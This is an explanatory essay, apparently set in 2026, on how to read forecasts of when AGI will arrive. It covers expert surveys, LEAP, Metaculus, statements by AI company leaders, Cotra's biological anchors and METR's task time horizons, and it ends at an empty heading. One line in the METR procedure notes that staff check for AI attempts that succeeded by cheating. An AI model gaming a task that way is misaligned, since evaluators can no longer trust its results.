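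A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't remove these framing effects, because every respondent still reads the same question. Other framing effects can be far bigger. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level ability since they started working in it. Extending those rates of progress gives a median of 19 years to human-level performance in the area. This favors the earlier date, since it is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But the median describes a typical area of AI, and full automation would require even the slowest area to reach human level.

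The survey is more useful for tracking opinion than for predicting when AGI will arrive. The same framing effects were present in 2022 and 2023, so they can't easily explain why the forecasts changed. Even the longer of the two HLMI answers in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else.

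The respondents were experts in building AI, but only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Less than three years after the survey, OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. People who misjudge the order of milestones by that much may still be roughly right about the date of the last one, but the error is a reason not to rely too heavily on their 2047 estimate.

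### LEAP's AGI question

LEAP is a standing panel whose experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. About 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Because the panel stays together, the Forecasting Research Institute can repeat questions to see who has changed their mind, and can score the answers once the outcomes are known.

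The Forecasting Research Institute asked its AGI question in Wave 8, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the threshold doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs with the help of AI.

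This threshold uses the same percentile as Expert AGI but allows fewer gaps. Expert AGI only covers most cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify and still be mediocre at negotiating contracts, for example. Under LEAP's definition, falling short in one occupation is enough to delay AGI, so it could be harder to reach than Exceptional AGI, which requires the 99th percentile but only on most tasks. LEAP's threshold also excludes any system that a company keeps to itself or that costs ten times as much as the people it would replace.

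A footnote to the institute's post gives a different definition, the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, but the vast majority of tasks could leave out whole occupations. The definition in the main text is longer and more precise, so it seems more likely to be the one panelists saw. But the post doesn't make this clear, so a reader comparing 2050 with another forecast has to allow for either definition.

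Superforecasters and experts both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, three years before the experts'.

The experts' overall median, which allows for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, is the year in which their conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in around 2057. The true curve probably flattens toward the end, which would make the date slightly earlier.

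The larger problem is that these figures are group medians. Three invented panelists show how much this can matter:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **25%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' actual beliefs is 25%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead. Measuring the error for LEAP would require the individual responses.

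The quartiles of 2039 and 2065 also understate the spread of opinion if they describe a typical expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions in LEAP's early waves, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from uncertainty within each person and half from disagreement between people. If the same holds for AGI, pooling everyone's forecasts would widen the range by roughly two-fifths.

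Panelists were forecasting when their colleagues would agree that AGI exists, not when it would arrive. This makes little difference to the probability of AGI by 2100. A panelist might think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by then, and that the panel has a 95% chance of recognizing it if it arrives and a 10% chance of declaring it if it doesn't. That panelist should answer 78%. The difference matters more for the dates. The argument over GPT-6 Astra shows how long people can dispute whether a system qualifies, and a panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and five years of argument should answer 2050.

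Experts on the panel think AI could bring very large changes in the 2030s even if AGI comes later. In the same wave, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would reach level 8 or above, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030.

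The institute repeated the Richter-scale question before any other, so it gives some idea of how the panel's forecasts are changing. Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, while the public's barely moved. The superforecasters had more to correct. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less.

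### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

Asking people to predict a panel's verdict can cause a more serious problem than a few years' delay. In LEAP's first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario.

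The panelists had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why that percentage isn't the scenario's probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect a fifth of colleagues to call it rapid.

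Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it did and 20% to say so if it didn't. The expected vote share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, which is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule because the rule penalizes the squared error. If the rule penalized the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. This panelist could therefore reasonably report 36% or 20% while believing 23%. The expected vote share equals the belief only in special cases, such as when the panelist expects everyone to recognize which scenario came true.

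Probably few panelists worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long and mostly described the scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted to answering with a plain probability. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the respondents thought they were answering.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about a vote because the result can be scored in 2030, whereas "was progress rapid?" has no objective answer. One of its researchers, Ezra Karger, added that asking for a forecast of the panel's view yields useful information even from a stubborn expert who would call any outcome rapid. He also thought the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted that this one question didn't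 undermine the rest, but would have preferred to ask panelists directly for their probabilities and then add a question that can be scored. That seems right, since it would add only one line to the questionnaire and would show readers what the experts believe.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also objected that respondents had to choose among the three scenarios, even though the slow one already included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought such a demanding baseline could raise everyone's expectations. One of the institute's researchers replied that others considered the slow scenario barely more advanced than existing AI. If respondents disagreed that much about what AI could do in 2025, that disagreement explains some of the difference in their forecasts.

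The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the vote-share problem because panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree, and then a year. The 80% is therefore a real probability, though it is the probability of majority agreement.

### Metaculus's weak and strong AGI

Metaculus users forecast specific tests, which leaves less to anyone's judgment. For "weak" AGI, someone must publicly announce a single system that can do all of the following:

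- converse well enough to meet the silver standard of the Loebner Prize, an old Turing-test competition
- work out whom or what a pronoun refers to in sentences that require common sense
- score at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is the harder question, which people usually call the "strong" AGI question. To count, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, score highly on exam questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and assemble a model car from instructions when given suitable robotic hardware.

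Neither question requires a system to do a job. A system could pass the exams and build the car without matching a good accountant, so strong AGI may be well below LEAP's threshold for office work, but LEAP's threshold doesn't involve robotics. Metaculus's 2030 and the LEAP experts' 2050 are therefore forecasts of different events, so the 20-year gap doesn't show how much the two groups disagree.

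The weak forecast fell quickly and then stalled. It was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In October 2025, the Metaculus median was August 15, 2027. By mid-2026, it had moved 19 days later, to September 3, 2027, with quartiles of September 2026 and November 2029.

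The strong forecast has moved more, and not always in the same direction.

| Date of forecast | Median for strong AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| 2023 | 2039 | 16 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | 4½ |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3½ |

The figures for 2020 and February 2026 come from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and the 2023 figure comes from Grace and colleagues. People usually quote the steep fall from 2070 to 2033, but the last two years have been less dramatic. Between early 2025 and October 2025, the Metaculus median for Matthew Barnett's 2020 question moved three and a half years later, to the October 2033 date recorded on the question's page. By late 2026 it had returned to within 11 days of its earlier position. Whether forecasters seem to be gaining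 or losing confidence in AGI therefore depends on which dates a reader compares.

The interquartile range narrowed over the same period, from eleven and a half years in early 2025 (October 2026 to April 2038) to eight and a half years by mid-2026 (March 2028 to October 2036). Much of the narrowing came from the lower quartile moving later as the earliest dates drew near or passed without AGI.

Some of the movement may come from changes in who was forecasting. Metaculus has no fixed panel, and the number of people forecasting on the strong question grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 in those two years. Newcomers can shift the median even if nobody changes their mind, and people who sign up to forecast AGI may take it more seriously than most. But in 2023, Samotsvety, a more selective group of experienced forecasters, had a similar median of 2043, compared with 2039 on Metaculus.

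80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, points out that Metaculus's combined forecasts have done well on near-term political and economic events. That record is some reason to take its AGI forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show that they are accurate several years ahead on a technology with no precedent.

The specific tests also have a weakness, because somebody has to run them. No company earns much by proving that its model can explore *Montezuma's Revenge* or build a toy car. Both questions could stay open for months after a system began doing most office work, because nobody had run the tests.

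## Read the estimates of company leaders and individual researchers

When a forecaster is named, readers can look up which capability the person meant, what they said before and what they stand to gain from being believed. But most executives and researchers give a range of years without saying how likely they think AGI is to arrive within it.

### What the company leaders expect

Legg is one of the few who give a probability. Digg reported that on November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%. He had put the chance by 2028 at 50% since 2009.

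The step from 50% to 65% is larger than it looks. When The Decoder reported the 50%, Legg expected minimal AGI in roughly two years. About half of that time has passed, and he doesn't seem to think AGI has arrived. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that it was premature to declare it achieved. If he had spread his 50 percentage points evenly over the two years, 25 of them would now be in the past. The other 25 would be a third of the remaining 75, so without new evidence his estimate should have fallen to about 33%.

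Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Other outlets give different earlier figures. Some of the change is simply because time passed. If he said three to five years in January, the same forecast in October would be roughly two and a quarter to four and a quarter years. In that case, the early end of his forecast has barely moved, while the late end is more than a year sooner.

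Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 and hardly any other physicist of the time could have done.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" for a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote in January that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. A year earlier, at Davos, he had given two to three years for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". Both statements point to 2027, so his early date didn't get later. The essay gives one to two years as a possibility, not a median. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel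 that he was about 90% confident of powerful AI within ten years, and he described one to three years as a 50/50 hunch.

It is harder to draw a single estimate from the statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In January 2025 he wrote that the company knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as Fortune (2025) reported. That September, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that do things people can't. In early 2026 he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, or come very close. A few days later he called that claim "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

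His most definite estimate came in an August 2026 interview for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) summarizes him as expecting OpenAI to declare by December that it has achieved AGI internally. ZN.ua's Ukrainian account, *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, is more cautious, saying that OpenAI may build such a system by then.

In 2025 Altman set targets of 2026 for an AI "research intern" and 2028 for a fully independent AI researcher, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. If AGI arrives in 2026 and the independent researcher still takes until 2028, what he calls AGI must be well short of a top scientist. But he may now expect the researcher sooner.

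Sam Altman's remarks about the singularity, the point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension, don't help with dates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that he said in July 2026 that it had arrived. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he said in December that humanity was "on the eve" of it and that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

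Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. In 2024 he had also expected this within one to two years, by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists that earlier forecast as missed.

### What the skeptics expect

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He still uses a definition from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Ten years is at the outer edge of a short timeline, so Karpathy counts as a skeptic mainly by comparison with his former colleagues.

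Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized. He disagrees with the company leaders mainly about method, since he doesn't expect language models to reach human-level AI. He has since left Meta and started a company to pursue a different approach.

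LeCun's and Karpathy's estimates are both older than the mathematical results of 2026, so either man may now expect AGI sooner.

Marcus hasn't named a year, but at the end of 2024 he bet Brundage that AI wouldn't be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing books and making scientific discoveries of prize-winning quality.

| Person | Date of statement | Capability meant | Estimate | Earlier estimate |
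|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2025 |
| Sam Altman | August 2026 | "AGI", inside OpenAI, without a clear definition | End of 2026 | Very capable models by 2030 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | 50% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognition | 2028–2029 | Three to five years away (earlier in 2026) |
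| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | About 50% by early 2029, 90% by 2036 | 2027 (for a similar level) |
| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Years away, perhaps 2034 | – |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Any economically valuable task | About 2035 | – |
| Gary Marcus | December 2024 | Eight of ten hard tasks | Not by the end of 2027 | – |

### Who really disagrees

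Two forecasts may both be right if the earlier date is for the easier capability, but they clearly conflict if it is for the harder one.

Legg's and Marcus's seemingly opposite forecasts have the same deadline, the end of 2027, but both could be right because they concern different levels of capability. Minimal AGI doesn't require writing a prize-winning book, which is one of Marcus's tasks. AI could reach minimal AGI in 2027 and still fail three of his tasks, which would be enough for him to win his bet.

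Legg and Hassabis both give dates around 2028, but for different levels of capability. Legg puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Counting from 2027, that gives 2030 to 2033 for something close to what Hassabis expects in 2028 or 2029. Unless Legg has shortened the interval since, their forecasts differ by one to five years. Both direct the new DeepMind Institute. Its launch essay defines AGI as all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and predicts that the remaining gaps will close "soon", which is consistent with both forecasts.

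Musk's estimate conflicts with Legg's. Musk expects an AI smarter than any human by the time Legg expects minimal AGI, and such an AI would presumably count as full AGI.

Hassabis's and Karpathy's estimates are about six years apart. Karpathy's definition is broader because valuable work includes physical jobs such as plumbing and surgery, and slow progress in robotics could account for some of the gap. But he also based his ten years on cognitive shortcomings, such as AI's failure to keep learning from experience, so leaving out physical work wouldn't make the two estimates agree. Karpathy's and Amodei's estimates are closer than their reputations suggest. Amodei's figures leave about a 40% chance that powerful AI arrives between 2029 and 2036, and Karpathy's date falls near the end of that period.

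Altman's estimate can't be confidently paired with another because it's unclear what he means by AGI. If he means minimal AGI, his estimate is about a year earlier than Legg's. If he means what Hassabis means, it is two or three years earlier than Hassabis's.

### Access to unreleased models

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. The day before GPT-6 Astra came out, Altman said that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", according to Axios (2026). He had grounds for saying this, because OpenAI had a stronger internal model, which it used for its Navier–Stokes proof. 80,000 Hours gives this kind of inside knowledge as a reason not to dismiss what leaders say.

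But an unreleased model mostly helps forecast the next year or so. It can show that a known weakness is about to disappear, and an outsider who expects that weakness to last until 2028 should take this evidence seriously. It is much less useful for predicting whether the last missing abilities will take three years or fifteen. Legg and Hassabis work at the same company and presumably see the same models, yet their estimates for full AGI differ.

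### Money

AI companies raise money and recruit staff on the expectation of rapid progress, so their leaders have a reason to predict it even if they doubt it will happen. The more often a leader would predict rapid progress without good grounds, the weaker the prediction is as evidence.

Suppose a leader whose internal evidence points to AGI within three years would say so 90% of the time, and a leader whose evidence doesn't would still say so 60% of the time, to please investors. A listener who initially sees a 30% chance that the leader has such evidence should raise it to only 39% on hearing the claim. If leaders without the evidence made the claim only 15% of the time, as might be true of insiders with no financial motive, the listener should raise it to 72%. A financial motive can therefore make a forecast nearly worthless as evidence, but it can't make the forecast evidence for a long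 timeline, because leaders with good grounds would also make the claim.

A speaker's motives matter most when nobody can check the statement. For years, the arrival of AGI would have had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. When reporters at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that using it as one has no downside. That is a good reason to ignore the announcement of an "AGI era", but a weaker reason to ignore Legg's 65% estimate, because it comes with a definition, a deadline and a proposed test.

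A company's need for investors can't explain every short estimate. In 2009, a year before he helped found DeepMind, Legg already estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

### Selection

Self-selection fits Legg's case better. People who think AGI is coming soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the staff of an AGI company would have short timelines even if nobody there exaggerated.

Selection mainly weakens arguments based on how many people agree. If a hundred employees of AI companies expect AGI by 2030, they don't provide a hundred independent opinions, because people who thought otherwise mostly took other jobs. Selection is less of an objection when someone changes their estimate. Hassabis chose his career decades ago, so that choice can't explain why he shortened his estimate during 2026. Selection also doesn't refute an argument, since a forecaster who joined a company because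 of some piece of evidence may have judged that evidence correctly.

A similar selection effect applies to critics. Journalists looking for an opposing view call people who are known for doubting AI, and those people have a reputation to protect. Todd recounts that Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who was one of the few to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. Public statements like this make it harder for critics to shorten their timelines later. LeCun also has money at stake, because his new company is worth more if language models stall. These motives are reasons to discount a critic's general skepticism, but not Marcus's bet, because its outcome doesn't depend on his motives.

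### People who moved against their interest

One way to test these explanations is to look for people who stood to lose something by speaking. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose company shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He continued to predict AGI within a few years. Greed can't explain that prediction, but selection still might, since he had chosen to work at OpenAI.

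Amodei's call for a slowdown is a less clear case. In September 2026 he said that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and that using this time for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He called the exponential pace of progress a warning sign in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*. An executive who cared only about sales would probably not ask for slower releases. But a slowdown that binds every company hurts a leading one less than its rivals might think, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Legg, who works at a competitor, called the proposal "worth considering".

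Altman has moved in the same direction. According to Sanders, he describes himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who found it hard to accept that AI needs limits, but he now wants them on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. This makes it more likely that he really expects very capable AI soon, though it doesn't make "by the end of 2026" any more precise.

Karpathy's case is a test of whether people who join AI companies may be selected for expecting AGI soon. He helped start a company to build AGI, yet he expects it later than the company's leaders do. 80,000 Hours observes that many skeptics now concede AGI could arrive within 20 years. Their concession deserves more weight than the same statement from an AI company, because it brings them closer to the view they are known for disputing.

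Sincere forecasts can still be wrong, so it helps to know how far off company leaders tend to be. Todd found that over 18 months of recent progress, things company leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years also took one to three times as long, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. Errors over months may not predict errors over years, but taking three times as long would be enough to move the late end of his forecast to Karpathy's date.

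## Extrapolate from computing power and task length

Many short timelines rely more on extrapolating a trend than on inside knowledge. The forecaster measures something that has grown steadily, estimates how much of it AGI requires, and calculates when the trend will reach that level. The best-known forecasts of this kind track either the computing power used to train AI or the length of the tasks AI can complete.

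### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "biological anchors" model uses brains and evolution to estimate how much computation the training would take.

The simplest anchor is a human upbringing. By a common estimate, the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, though the figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so their brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to estimates between these two, of the computation needed to train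 an artificial neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain. Her resulting probability distribution spans many powers of ten.

She then projected how much computation the biggest spender could buy. Computation per dollar would double about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution affordable by then. In her projection, it reaches 50% in about 2050.

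Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 2.4-fold a year, which would close a millionfold shortfall in 16 years. Spending grew and algorithms improved much faster than that. Epoch AI has since estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, and that the amount needed for a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. At those rates, a millionfold shortfall would close in five to six years. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on computing power now center on the 2030s.

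Faster growth in computing power doesn't show how much computation AGI requires. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times as many as a brain performs in 30 years, and GPT-4 was not AGI. This is a reason not to take the upbringing estimate at face value, and Cotra had already raised it on the assumption that machines learn less efficiently than children. But the evolution estimate is nearly sixteen powers of ten higher than the computation used to train GPT-4, and nobody knows where in that range the requirement for AGI falls.

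Growth in computing power has also slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times more effective computation than companies can now use, and algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Closing the gap would take about 2.4 years if computing power grew sixfold a year and 3.4 years if it grew 2.5-fold, a delay of one year. Without any progress in algorithms, the delay would be more than three and a half years.

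Chip sales are only a rough guide to the size of training runs, because chips stay in service for years and companies use many of them to run finished models. Even so, 2.5-fold growth is faster than the 1.9-fold or so a year that Cotra assumed for a single run from hardware and spending combined.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The other method avoids the question of how much computation AGI needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what models can already do on a scale of human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

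1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. Where it lacks reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own test runs.
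2. The AI model gets the same tasks and a set of tools, and makes six separate attempts at each. Staff check for attempts that succeeded by cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. It gives the model's chance of success at each task length, with length on a logarithmic scale.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
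5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The curve in the third step is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls off. A hypothetical model with h = 40 hours and k = 1 succeeds at 40-hour tasks half the time and at 80-hour tasks a third of the time. Its 80% horizon is 10 hours, and its 99% horizon is 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

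A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 40 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

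The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. As METR (2026) explains, the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and the hard tasks separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks but no better on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't got worse at anything. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, puts the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude.

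### The update of November 2026

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time then fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough for the models it tested. The suite it introduced in January (METR, 2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 were eight hours or longer. People had been timed on just five of those 31, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't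 take the 12 hours literally. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) extended METR's scale with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and the exponential trend held. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main figures: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month rate.

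The horizon's growth sped up while growth in chip sales slowed, so more chips can't fully explain the speed-up. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. If part of the speed-up came from moving computing power into this kind of training, growth could slow again once little computing power is left to move.

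Kinniment and colleagues also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did much worse on these. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

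Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated those from a year ago "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the fact that no model produced a useful design, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Faisal, describing the same results, says no model cleared the bar. The safest reading is that the best models have come close to METR's minimum standard but have not clearly passed it.

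The way models learn may explain the difference. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a model can try thousands of times in a day. A researcher who chooses a new research direction may not learn for a year whether it was a good choice, and even then colleagues may disagree. Reinforcement learning has much less feedback to use in such cases. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

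### From a work week to a work-year

A natural target for extrapolation is a task that would take a person a full work-year, or about 2,000 hours. METR's latest result is about a work week, or 40 hours, so the horizon has to grow 50-fold, which is 5.6 doublings. That would take about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 40 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, the horizon would reach a work-year in spring 2028 at the faster rate or at the end of 2029 at the older one.

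*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes a similar but more formal projection of when task horizons will reach a workday, workweek, work-month and work-year. Following METR's warning, it fits its trend lines without any model whose horizon exceeds 16 hours, so the lines must extend seven doublings beyond the usable data to reach a work-year. Its uncertainty bands reflect differences between models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. The paper presents its dates as conditional on the trend continuing, not as a forecast that AI will replace anything.

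ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in November without treating the human timings as exact. If every timing were too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's averages include only the people who succeeded. METR suspects that its horizons are instead too long, because its testers know less about each task than people who do similar work in their regular jobs, and so take longer.

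These errors have a limited effect on the forecast date because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach 2,000 hours if its true value in September 2026 was 40 hours, or was lower or higher than that by a factor of 2.3.

| Horizon in September 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
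| 17 hours | 25 months (late 2028) | 48 months (late 2030) |
| 40 hours | 20 months (spring 2028) | 40 months (end of 2029) |
| 92 hours | 16 months (early 2028) | 31 months (spring 2029) |

At the faster rate, being wrong by a factor of 2.3 moves the date by about four months. Choosing between the two rates moves it by a year or more in every row. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a modeling mistake that had inflated recent horizons. Some fell by 20%, which moves the date by little more than a month at the faster rate.

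ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

### Whether the line stays straight

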